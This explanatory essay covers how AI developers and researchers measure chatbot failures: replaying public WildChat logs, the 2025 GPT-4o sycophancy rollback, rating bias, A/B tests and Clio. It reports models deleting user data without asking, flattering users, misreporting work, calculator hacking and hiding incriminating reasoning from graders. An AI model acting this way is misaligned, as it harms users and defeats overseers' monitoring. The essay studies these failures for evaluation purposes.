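One later forecast, based on simulated coding tasks, was that GPT-5.6 Sol would be more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI partly checked this by monitoring its own employees' use, and found increases "of similar magnitude". The company gives no figures for this comparison, and some of the prefixes came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which made the forecast easier.

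In September 2026 OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks with its next model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's other alignment tests suggest that the improvement is real. But OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning and better at controlling what it writes there. If the graders relied on reasoning, as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol, some of the drop in flags may come from misalignment that they could no longer detect. Running the same graders on real traffic would not detect it either.

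## Public chat logs as a substitute for private traffic

Government institutes, academics and safety groups also want to know how often chatbots fail in ordinary use, but the best evidence is in private conversations, which developers usually cannot share. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests whether outsiders could forecast failure rates by replaying public conversations instead. Sheahan and Carroll work at OpenAI, so they could check their forecasts against the failure rates in real ChatGPT traffic.

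WildChat is a public collection of about a million chatbot conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. To build it, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) put two free chatbots, one running GPT-3.5 and the other GPT-4, on Hugging Face, a website where developers share machine-learning models. Users didn't need an account, but they had to consent, on two separate screens, to the researchers collecting and publishing what they wrote.

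### Who used WildChat

An offer like this appeals to some people more than others. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, suspect the users were more technical than average, since the chatbots were on a site for developers. Free access without a login may also have attracted people with low incomes, people who wanted to push the model with explicit requests, and people in countries that ban ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues traced about 26% of users' internet addresses to Russia and China, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT. People with a medical or legal problem they wanted to keep private presumably had reason to stay away, although some users disclosed sensitive details.

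A small number of heavy users shaped the collection. Fiction, including role play and erotica, makes up 34% of the English conversations, but 7.1% when Gupta and colleagues count one conversation per user. Two percent of the people who asked for fiction accounted for more than 80% of the fiction conversations. Zhao and colleagues found that 211 users sent one jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around a model's restrictions, 3,903 times.

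This concentration can greatly change a forecast. Suppose a model fails in 2% of fiction conversations and 0.2% of all others. Its overall failure rate is 0.81% if fiction is 34% of the traffic and 0.33% if fiction is 7.1%, a 2.5-fold difference due only to the weighting.

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared WildChat with conversations from about 12,000 randomly chosen users of Bing Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot. The table gives the share of conversations on several topics among light users (people active on ten days or fewer).

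| Topic | Bing Copilot, light users | WildChat, light users |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 21.6% |
| Programming | 5.1% | 14.5% |
| Entertainment | 4.8% | 2.8% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.6% |

WildChat's overall mix of topics was closer to that of Copilot's heaviest users than to that of its light users. Some of the gap with light users arises because Copilot was part of a search engine, and simple factual lookups made up between half and two thirds of its conversations. ChatGPT's light users may differ less from WildChat's users.

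*Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) reports that a newer version, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025. Hicke and Tomlinson found that much of the later traffic consists of identical templates for jobs such as translation, which suggests that people had connected software to the free chatbots. They dropped everything from September 2024 onwards. The newer version also provides little information about how people's use develops. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that nearly 95% of its users have only one conversation, though some of these users may be the same person at a different internet address.

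### How accurate the forecasts were

Sheahan and Carroll picked about 100,000 WildChat conversations at random and had five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking, each write a new final reply. A grader checked the replies for 19 kinds of failure, nearly the same list as in OpenAI's study of private traffic. The researchers then compared the failure rates with those from roughly 200,000 or more real conversations per model.

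The forecasts distinguished common failures from rare ones fairly well, with a correlation of 0.65 between forecast and real rates. But the margin was still wide. 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, so if a forecast is 10 failures per 100,000 replies, the real rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 110.

Recent private conversations give better forecasts than public chat logs. For three of the models, Williams and colleagues found an average multiplicative error of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT traffic. They also used WildChat to predict which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure. These predictions were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

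Once a company has published one model's failure rates, outsiders can probably forecast the next model's rates better from those than from WildChat. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, copying the previous model's real rates worked about as well as replaying private traffic. WildChat is more useful when a company has published nothing, or when a new model introduces a new failure. For example, GPT-5.1's calculator hacking was about as common on WildChat prompts as in real use, even though much older models had written the earlier replies in those conversations.

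Sheahan and Carroll ran the models with the same safety systems as ChatGPT and let their grader read the models' private reasoning, neither of which an outsider could do. When they hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misalignment categories rose only from 3.6 to 4.0. The error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, because a grader can hardly tell that a model concealed its uncertainty without seeing its reasoning. They did not measure how much accuracy an outsider would lose without ChatGPT's safety systems.

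### Failures that need tools

Sheahan and Carroll consider six of the 19 categories to be the most relevant to agents: misreporting finished work, promising to work in the background, fabricating facts, lying about tools, calculator hacking and concealing uncertainty. Errors in these six categories were about 37 times larger than in the other 13.

WildChat prompts rarely create the situations in which these failures happen. About 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. A model can misstate what a tool returned only if it has used one. Suppose a model does this in 1% of the replies that involve tools. If 20% of real replies involve tools, the overall failure rate is 0.2%. If only 1% of the replies to WildChat prompts involve tools, the forecast is 0.01%, which is 20 times too low even though the failure rate among replies that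 involve tools is the same in both settings. An outsider who knew how often real replies involve tools could correct for this by reweighting, but only for kinds of task that occur somewhere in WildChat.

The figure of 37 probably reflects a few very large errors. A multiplicative error is never below 1, so the six categories must have averaged at least 37. Yet the average for all eight misalignment categories, which include these six, was 3.6. Both figures can be right only if the researchers averaged in different ways. For example, the 3.6 could be a geometric mean, which limits the influence of extreme values. The gap seems real, because the six categories also scored significantly worse on a measure that allows for sampling noise. All the real rates came from ChatGPT, where agent tasks are much less common than in the coding agent Codex, so WildChat would probably be even worse for forecasting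 how coding agents fail.

### Ranking models from four companies

Companies do not give competitors their private logs, so public prompts are one of the few ways to compare different companies' models on the same real requests. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies. They used GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag replies that contained anything misaligned, and ranked the models by how often their replies were flagged. They did not give it a list of failures to look for, because companies have different rules about what content is allowed.

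Sheahan and Carroll compared their WildChat ranking with published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models. Petri generates long artificial conversations that try to provoke serious misbehaviour, such as deception or undermining oversight. Most WildChat conversations are short and ordinary, yet the two rankings were almost the same. For the 11 models in both, the rank correlation was 0.973, and the methods agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. The Petri chart left some models unnamed, so Sheahan and Carroll inferred their identities from their release dates.

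Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement between the WildChat and Petri scores, but don't know which is right. Models that behave well in ordinary conversations may also behave well when the stakes are high, in which case WildChat measures something broad. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults, such as inventing facts or complying too readily, and the agreement would then be weak evidence about serious misbehaviour. A researcher could find out more by removing the common faults from Petri's scores and ranking the models again. Release dates may also explain some of the agreement, because both sets of scores follow a similar trend over time, and any two tests on which newer models do better will tend to rank models alike.

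The ranking involves a conflict of interest because an OpenAI model judged OpenAI's models against those of its competitors. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that the judge may prefer replies from OpenAI's models, since OpenAI trains its models to follow similar policies. They repeated the comparison with o3 as the judge and got almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.971, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could have the same preference. The match with Petri is better evidence against a large bias because a different company, Anthropic, built Petri, though Anthropic has its own interest in how the models rank.

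WildChat may add its own bias. Gupta and colleagues found that about one in ten of its English conversations is sexually explicit, so a company's policy on erotica could noticeably affect its models' scores. Williams and colleagues warn that WildChat may work best for OpenAI's models because it came from earlier versions of ChatGPT. Nobody has checked the forecasts for other companies' models against those models' real traffic.

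### Which users the logs should resemble

WildChat can represent some groups' conversations better than others'. Chatterji and colleagues classified nearly 80% of ChatGPT use as practical guidance, seeking information or writing. About 10% of messages asked for tutoring or teaching, and 0.4% were games and role play. These figures can't be compared directly with WildChat's 34% fiction share, because Chatterji and colleagues may have counted some fiction as writing. Gupta and colleagues point out that recent reports from OpenAI and Anthropic do not mention erotic content, although there is plenty of other evidence that people use chatbots for it. Company reports may therefore omit some of the uses that make WildChat look unusual.

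Programming is easier to compare, but the estimates disagree. Zhao and colleagues classified 6.7% of a sample of English WildChat conversations as coding, less than half of Hicke and Tomlinson's figure for light users. The 2026 study of donated ChatGPT histories, *How People Use ChatGPT*, concludes that WildChat overestimates programming by four to seven times relative to a broader sample. All of these estimates suggest more programming than ChatGPT's 4.2%, but programming made up 33% of Claude's work-related conversations. WildChat may therefore contain too much programming to represent ChatGPT and too little to represent Claude.

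ChatGPT's users have also changed since the WildChat conversations took place. OpenAI now reports more than a billion users and says people over 35 are using ChatGPT more in nearly every country. In France and Czechia, that age group's share of messages rose by over ten percentage points in a year. Images and other media account for 7.8% of messages. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that people with typically feminine names now make up more than half of users. *How People Use ChatGPT* found that, in the donated histories from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, the share of conversations in which people mainly express themselves grew over three years from a few percent to about a fifth or more. The same study notes that Claude's use is concentrated in high-income countries, according to Anthropic's usage reports.

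The other large public collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, is even older than most of WildChat. Its conversations took place between April and August 2023 on websites where people try out and compare models. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes them as shorter than WildChat's, with more edge cases and ill-defined tasks. Judging by the sample in *Whose Facts Count?*, English is about three times as common in LMSYS-Chat-1M as among internet users.

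Internet users are a sensible target population for checking whether public model rankings reflect the needs of people around the world, but the wrong one for forecasting a particular chatbot's failure rate. That rate depends on who uses the chatbot, how much they write and in which language. Many people whose first language is not English may write to a chatbot in English.

Chinese speakers illustrate the difference between internet users and ChatGPT users. They are a large share of internet users, but many live in China and cannot use ChatGPT there. WildChat is 53% English and 13% Chinese, which is closer to the language mix of internet users than LMSYS-Chat-1M is. But if many of the Chinese conversations came from people without access to ChatGPT, they make WildChat less like ChatGPT's traffic. Current users can also be the wrong group to match. If a chatbot works badly in Hindi, Hindi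 speakers may give up on it, and then even a sample that matches its traffic perfectly will contain few of the failures that drove them away.

### Donated, written and simulated conversations

Unlike WildChat, some newer collections don't depend on a special website. *ShareChat* (2025) gathers conversations that users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok chose to share publicly. These conversations come from real products, but people probably share ones that are funny, impressive or alarming, so the collection can't be used to measure how common a failure is.

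Complete histories are more promising because a donor hands over dull conversations along with memorable ones. *Bowling with ChatGPT* used histories that people had requested under European data protection law. The conversations averaged six turns, nearly twice as many as WildChat's. Donors still aren't typical users. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, they were workers on a website for small paid tasks, and two thirds were men. But the researchers knew each donor's age and gender, so they could reweight for those traits, whereas WildChat's users are anonymous.

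WildChat lacks the long tasks and tool calls found in agent sessions, but some public collections of coding sessions contain them. To test whether models can recognise evaluations, Li and colleagues drew most of their agent transcripts from one such collection, DataClaw. They sampled across projects, models and session lengths, and added cases in which agents had deleted data or taken other unauthorised actions. These transcripts cannot be used to estimate a failure rate, because the bad cases were selected deliberately and programmers are unlikely to publish sessions that involve an employer's confidential code. Replaying a session also requires the original files, which a transcript alone does not provide.

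Paid writers can produce conversations without exposing anyone's private information. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) describes 800 dialogues, most by professional writers from Upwork, the freelance marketplace where the researchers work. The writers played both sides of conversations on topics like choosing a phone or cancelling a subscription. Language models then wrote alternative versions of individual lines, and five people judged whether each alternative was reasonable and how closely it matched the original.

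This is a good way to test whether a model can hold a conversation in situations the researchers choose, but it doesn't measure how often those situations arise. The researchers avoided coding and complex mathematics and asked for long dialogues, which average about 11 turns. The writers were also imagining a conversation between two people, and real users may write differently when they know they are talking to a machine.

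Simulated users, which are language models playing the part of people, are cheaper still, but different models can make the same mistakes. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six models answer 60 survey questions as if they were people from 12 countries, and compared the results with real surveys. About 58% of the variation in error was common to all six models, so an answer could be wrong even when every model agreed on it. About 65% of the shared error was the same in every country, so it cancelled out when Zerhoudi compared two countries. Even then, about 64% of the comparisons with enough data for a clear verdict were off by more than ten percentage points.

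The study tested survey answers, but simulated chatbot users may have similar problems. Zerhoudi cites earlier work showing that simulated users are more cooperative than real people, which makes agents look more capable than they are. If every simulator is too cooperative, using more of them will not reveal the error. The error would cancel out in a comparison of two agents only if the extra cooperation helped both equally.

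Real data can correct some of the shared error. Zerhoudi measured it in seven countries, subtracted it from the simulated answers for the other five, and reduced the average error from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. Outsiders could try the same with chatbots if developers published some real failure rates. They could measure how far estimates from WildChat or simulated users differ from those rates, then adjust their forecasts for models whose real rates are unknown.

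## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and what user reactions measure

In the studies of replayed conversations, language models judged whether a reply was a failure. A company can also judge replies by its users' reactions, such as what they rate highly and whether they come back. OpenAI used such reactions in April 2025 when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It withdrew the update within days. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

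### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI trains its chatbots partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

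The offline tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. The release process included no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the metrics and released it.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes how the company tested the update. Engineers made many versions, picked the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, and tried those on users. Users preferred the replies of a version that staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

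The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, people who talked to the model noticed a problem that did not show up in the metrics.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained publicly straight away, and by Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Real use exposed the fault within days, but the public complaints were not enough to tell how many people it affected.

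OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account on 2 May, it also blamed its release process and promised to let problems such as deception or a bad personality block a release even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight, announce even small updates and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. Volunteers may spot problems that staff miss, but they are self-selected too, so their average opinion is weak evidence of what other users think.

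### Who leaves a rating

Thumbs ratings come from the small minority of users who choose to give them. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) found that researchers rated fewer than 2% of the reports that the tools wrote for them.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of Claude conversations, reports that 75.7% of Claude's ratings were thumbs-up in October 2024 and 73.4% in November, so it isn't safe to assume that most ratings are complaints. The study warns against comparing rates in these rated conversations with rates in general traffic.

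The correction for selective rating by Morandi and Viswanathan is Bayesian, meaning that it combines the observed ratings with prior assumptions about how people rate. The arithmetic is easiest to see for a single topic. Let q be the share of users who are satisfied, and let κ be how many times as likely a dissatisfied user is to leave a rating as a satisfied one. Then

q ÷ (1 − q) = κ × (thumbs up ÷ thumbs down)

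If users give three thumbs-up for every thumbs-down, which is roughly Claude's ratio, satisfaction is 50% when κ is one third, 75% when κ is 1 and 90% when κ is 3. The method assumes that κ is probably around 2.5 and that satisfied users rate about 7% of the time. It lets both figures vary between topics and makes no strong assumption about satisfaction.

Their simulation used 20,000 replies and counted a reply as good if GPT-4 had scored it at least 7 out of 10. The researchers dropped nearly half of the replies because the software could not assign them to a topic. In the main test, dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely as satisfied users to leave a rating. The true share of good replies was 62.5%. The raw ratings gave 26.2%, and the corrected estimate was 54.8%, with a 95% interval of 37.6% to 72.0%.

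The interval contained the true value in all 50 repetitions, but it was typically 40 points wide, too wide for a developer to choose between two versions a few points apart. The method's error of 4 to 13 points comes from runs that varied how selective the simulated users were.

| How much likelier dissatisfied users were to rate, at most | Error of raw ratings (points) | Error of corrected estimate (points) |
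|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 3 times | 18.0 | 4.4 |
| 10 times | 36.3 | 7.7 |
| 30 times | 43.0 | 12.9 |

The paper's abstract reports an error of 25 to 43 points in the raw ratings, but the detailed results show an error of only 2.5 points when both groups were equally likely to rate. In that case, the correction made the estimate five times worse because it adjusted for a bias that didn't exist.

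The test conditions also favored the method. The simulated satisfied users had baseline response rates between 2% and 12%, which average exactly the 7% that the method assumed. About 17% of the replies in the main test received a rating, compared with the 0.5% to 5% that Morandi and Viswanathan cite for real products.

For a real product, they suggest provisionally assuming that half of users are satisfied and setting κ to the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up. But with that value, the right-hand side of the equation is always 1, so the estimated satisfaction is 50% whatever the ratings were. The method's wide ranges would make this result less precise, but the starting guess would still come from the assumption, not from users.

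Even a perfect correction for which users leave ratings would not account for users who give bad replies a thumbs-up or good replies a thumbs-down. Real users often do this, but the simulated users never did.

### Approval and benefit

People can like a reply that is bad for them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first measured how readily 11 language models took the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong. On average, the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases.

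The researchers then ran two randomised experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict where the community had found them at fault, and read either a sycophantic reply or one that agreed with the community. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model over eight rounds.

In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher for quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Compared with people who got the other replies, those who got sycophantic ones were also surer that they were in the right, by 62% in the imagined conflicts and 25% in the real ones. They were less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28% and 10% respectively.

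The imagined conflicts give clearer evidence of harm because outsiders had agreed that the person was wrong, and participants' approval still went up as their judgment got worse. Nobody had judged who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right to feel more confident. Both experiments measured intentions immediately afterwards, and people may behave differently later.

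OpenAI's first proposal, to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, would solve this only if users eventually noticed the harm. Measuring return visits wouldn't solve it, because HH raised those too. Return visits may also be only weakly related to quality. In the study of research tools, 62.3% of users returned after a report that a language model judged high quality, and 54.7% after one it judged low quality.

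Some users also still preferred GPT-4o after months of using it. OpenAI removed the model in August 2025, when it launched the less flattering GPT-5, and restored it after users objected. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said it did so because some users needed more time to move their existing work and some preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. Users could prefer GPT-4o's style because it helped them, because they enjoyed the flattery, or for both reasons, and their ratings would look the same in each case.

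### A training signal as a check

Suppose a reply's rating depends on how much it helps and how much it flatters. Among versions of a model that were not trained on ratings, the one rated highest may well be the most helpful. Once training rewards high ratings, the model can raise them by helping more or by flattering more, and the ratings no longer show which it did. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to GPT-4o's training, then used the same kind of data as one of the measures in its A/B tests. A good result on that measure was therefore partly a sign that the training had worked as designed. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's own teams concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

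Choosing between versions by their user ratings can do the same damage, even if no version was trained on ratings. If five versions are equally helpful and differ only in how much they flatter, a company that releases the one with the best ratings will release the most flattering one. OpenAI both trained on users' approval and picked the version that stood out among a handful of candidates.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) had already reported that training on simulated user feedback produced harmful behaviour aimed at particular users. The average rating can stay high if only a few users receive such replies. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows that such training can produce this behaviour, but not how often it does so with real users.

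OpenAI measured sycophancy directly in its next main model, GPT-5. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. In early A/B tests, it then graded a random sample of replies to real users and found that sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

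This is a much better check than thumbs ratings, because it includes replies that nobody rated and counts flattery that users enjoyed. But training now used a sycophancy score too. If the same grader produced both that score and the final measurement, GPT-5 may have learned to avoid the flattery that the grader detects while keeping subtler kinds. A grader not used in training, or a sample labelled by people, would give stronger evidence.

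OpenAI also continued to train on some user reactions. GPT-5 has a router, a component that selects which model answers each message. OpenAI trains it on when users switch models, which replies they prefer, and measured correctness.

### What random assignment fixes

Random assignment makes the two groups in an A/B test alike on average, so any difference in the metric beyond chance is due to the version. Random assignment is therefore the best way to find out which version scores higher, but it doesn't change what the metric measures. When Cheng and colleagues assigned people at random, the sycophantic replies scored higher on quality, trust and willingness to return. Random assignment also can't undo the effect of training on approval, because the trained model flatters whichever users are assigned to it.

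Self-selection remains a problem too, since people decide whether to rate after they have seen the reply. In the earlier ratings example, 90% of users were satisfied but only 75% of ratings were favourable. Suppose a new version satisfies the same 90%, but its flattery makes satisfied users twice as likely to rate. The favourable share rises to 86%, so the new version appears 11 points better although users are no more satisfied. If both versions had the same effect on who rates, the better one would still come out ahead, but the size of its lead would be wrong.

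An A/B test also measures only differences between versions, so it can't reveal a fault that both versions share. After withdrawing HH, OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March. By then, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. A test of HH against GG could at best have shown that HH was worse.

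### When users choose the model

Companies have far more ordinary logs than A/B test results, but the users in those logs often choose their own model, which can bias its ratings. After OpenAI restored GPT-4o, for example, many of its users had presumably gone back because they liked it, so its ratings would come largely from people who already liked it. Routers can also bias comparisons between models. GPT-5's router sends harder questions to a slower reasoning model, which could make that model look worse than it is.

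Suppose that two models, A and B, are equally good. Half of all users are experts, who are satisfied with 60% of replies from either model, while everyone else is satisfied with 90%. Across the whole population, users would be satisfied with 75% of replies from either model. But if experts make up 80% of A's users and 20% of B's, the satisfaction rate in the logs is 66% for A and 84% for B. Reweighting can correct this difference only if the logs record which users are experts.

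In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis work out how to make a valid comparison from three sources:

- The log holds a large number of requests, replies and scores, but users chose the model.
- A small randomised experiment holds the same kinds of data for users who got a model at random.
- An offline simulator reruns any model on stored requests, which gives new replies without scores.

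Let r(x, m) be the average score that users in the experiment give to reply m when the request is x. The value of model a for that request is then

q(x, a) = the average of r(x, m) over the replies m that the simulator produces when it runs model a on x

Averaging q over all requests gives the model's overall value. The simulator shows what each model would write, and the experiment shows how a typical user would score it. The formula doesn't use the log. Logged scores can't replace the experiment, even for the exact same request and reply, because they come only from people who chose the model that wrote the reply. In the example, mostly experts read A's replies, so a reply of average quality would get a logged score of 66% instead of 75%.

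The log becomes useful once the experiment has made the comparison valid. A small experiment gives a noisy estimate of r. Patterns in the log, corrected using the experiment's scores, can reduce that noise.

The result depends on several assumptions. The simulator must reproduce what the model would have written, and the experiment must cover the same mix of requests as the target population. The user's hidden traits must affect the reply only through the stored request. This assumption fails if a chatbot draws on memories that the record leaves out. The model must affect the score only through its reply, so the method also fails if a user's loyalty to a familiar model name changes the score. The proof covers only single replies, because in a longer conversation the user's traits shape what comes next.

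When the scores are user ratings, everyone in the experiment has to give one, because relying on volunteers would bring back self-selection. The formula estimates whatever the score measures, so if users rate replies by how much they like them, the result is an unbiased estimate of approval.

Jin and Syrgkanis tested six ways of combining the log and the experiment. One test used 48 difficult news articles and 20 summarising systems, with a language model scoring each summary. The researchers built artificial logs and experiments from these scores, then measured how much quality each method's recommendation lost compared with picking the best system for each article. Averaged over 48 settings, a method that pooled both sources lost 4.8% more than the best method in each setting. Using the log alone lost 7.9% more, and using the experiment alone lost 8.8% more.

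The log helped most when the experiment was very small. With 2,000 logged scores and 20 experimental ones, using the experiment alone gave a loss of 0.0170 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0128 for the best method that used the log. With 200 experimental scores, the experiment alone did slightly better, at 0.0121 against 0.0128. These differences are not very reliable, because chance can presumably produce gaps of about this size. The experiment-only method ignores the log, yet its loss with 20 scores was 0.0170 in the runs with a small log and 0.0140 in those with a large one.

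In a second test, on fixes to software bugs, the best method depended on how quality was scored. When the score mostly reflected the size and focus of a fix, the best method learned useful features from the log and took the scores from the experiment. When the score gave more weight to whether the fix worked, methods that used the log's scores did better. No method was best in every case, and neither test involved a live product with real users choosing models. Jin and Syrgkanis still advise companies to run a live randomised trial before deciding which model to deploy.

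### Searching for conversations that turn sour

User reactions can also help a company decide where to look for failures. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses language models to search past ChatGPT conversations for cases where the user's mood worsens. The models then assess whether ChatGPT did something wrong that could explain the change, quote their evidence and group similar cases, so nobody has to list the possible failures beforehand.

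In one case, a user asked ambiguously for a spreadsheet macro, and ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows without asking or making a backup. The user later reported that all their data was gone. A grader that saw only the request and the code might have missed the problem. In another case, a user asked where an earthquake had just struck, and ChatGPT insisted on the wrong earthquake, relying on outdated sources. The search caught a third case by luck. A user wanted help with messages pleading for a gift card, in what looked like a scam, and the search wrongly flagged the pleading as the user's own distress.

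Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Users' reactions to violations may explain only part of that difference. In a longer conversation, the user's mood has more time to worsen and more replies could break a rule. A complaint also makes a violation easier for a grader to spot.

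As a grader, GPT-5 was better than the older, weaker models o3 and o1 at finding real problems without raising false alarms, and its severity scores were closer to those of human experts. The test contained a higher proportion of bad behaviour than real traffic does, so false alarms would make up a larger share of what the graders flag in practice. According to Sheahan, OpenAI does not use mood as a training target. This should help keep mood useful as a warning sign.

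A doubled rate of violations makes it worthwhile to search the conversations that turn sour, but most violations could still be in other conversations. If a share s of conversations turns sour and those are twice as likely as the rest to contain a violation, they make up 2s/(1 + s) of all conversations with violations. That is about 10% if one conversation in twenty turns sour, and 33% if one in five does. The search can therefore find new kinds of failure, but it can't measure how common they are.

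Many users leave without showing any reaction. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used a language model to label 100,000 English WildChat conversations and found some kind of failure in 63% of them. The user gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of the failures, and only 12% of the failures were plainly visible. The most common pattern was the "walkaway", in which the user abruptly stops writing. In another, the "confidence trap", the chatbot gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it.

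The 79% overstates how often people stay silent when they have a chance to react. In 63% of the conversations the user wrote only one message, so no later message could show displeasure. Among longer conversations, Potts and Sudhof put the share of failures that were invisible at 50%. They also had newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message requests. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, but the remaining failures were still mostly invisible, which is almost guaranteed when the user doesn't write back.

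The labels are also somewhat uncertain. Two language models agreed on 94% of cases when they worked from the same summary of each conversation, but on 86% when they read the conversations themselves. Sheahan's graders look for subtler signs than an open complaint, so they would probably find some of the failures that Potts and Sudhof call invisible, but a user who leaves after one bad answer gives them no reaction to grade. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can often test an answer, so a search based on reactions will tend to find coding errors more easily than mistakes that users cannot check.

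A search for worsening moods will also miss harm that users enjoy. The people who complained about HH had recognised the flattery, but someone it had convinced of a bad idea might have ended the conversation happier. One of the first signs of trouble with ChatGPT, in March 2025, was a series of emails to Altman and other OpenAI leaders from people delighted with their conversations. Some wrote that the chatbot understood them as no person ever had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was then searching conversations for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, but not yet for psychological distress. To find such harm, an evaluator has to define it and then look for it in conversations chosen without regard to the user's reaction.

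## Measuring rare harms in 1.5 million Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, a team led by Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic searched 1.5 million Claude conversations, chosen at random from a single week, for cases in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Users might enjoy this kind of harm or never notice it. Severe cases were rare, which makes them hard to count because a grader's false alarms can outnumber the real ones.

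### Studying conversations that nobody reads

People can't read traffic on this scale. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages. Reading also exposes users' secrets to staff. Anthropic built a tool called Clio, in which language models read the conversations and analysts see only descriptions of large groups. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

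1. Clio extracts features from each conversation, such as its length, its language and a short summary of what the user wanted. The model that writes the summary has instructions to leave out private details.
2. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then clusters summaries with similar numbers.
3. A model reads a sample of summaries from each cluster, along with similar ones from outside it, and writes a title and description.
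4. A model arranges the clusters into a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

To protect privacy, Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts. A language model then removes any cluster whose description still contains private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the conversations contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final descriptions. A language model made these judgments, and it was right 98% of the time on a separate test.

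Staff compared 200 conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations sometimes left out topics. Tamkin and colleagues also generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics, and Clio matched 94% of them to the right topic. It matched 84% on a similar set about harmful topics. They attribute part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness about such material, which also lowered the quality of the artificial conversations. The average topic in these tests made up about a twentieth of the data, so the results are weak evidence about whether Clio would notice something that happens in one conversation in 1,000.

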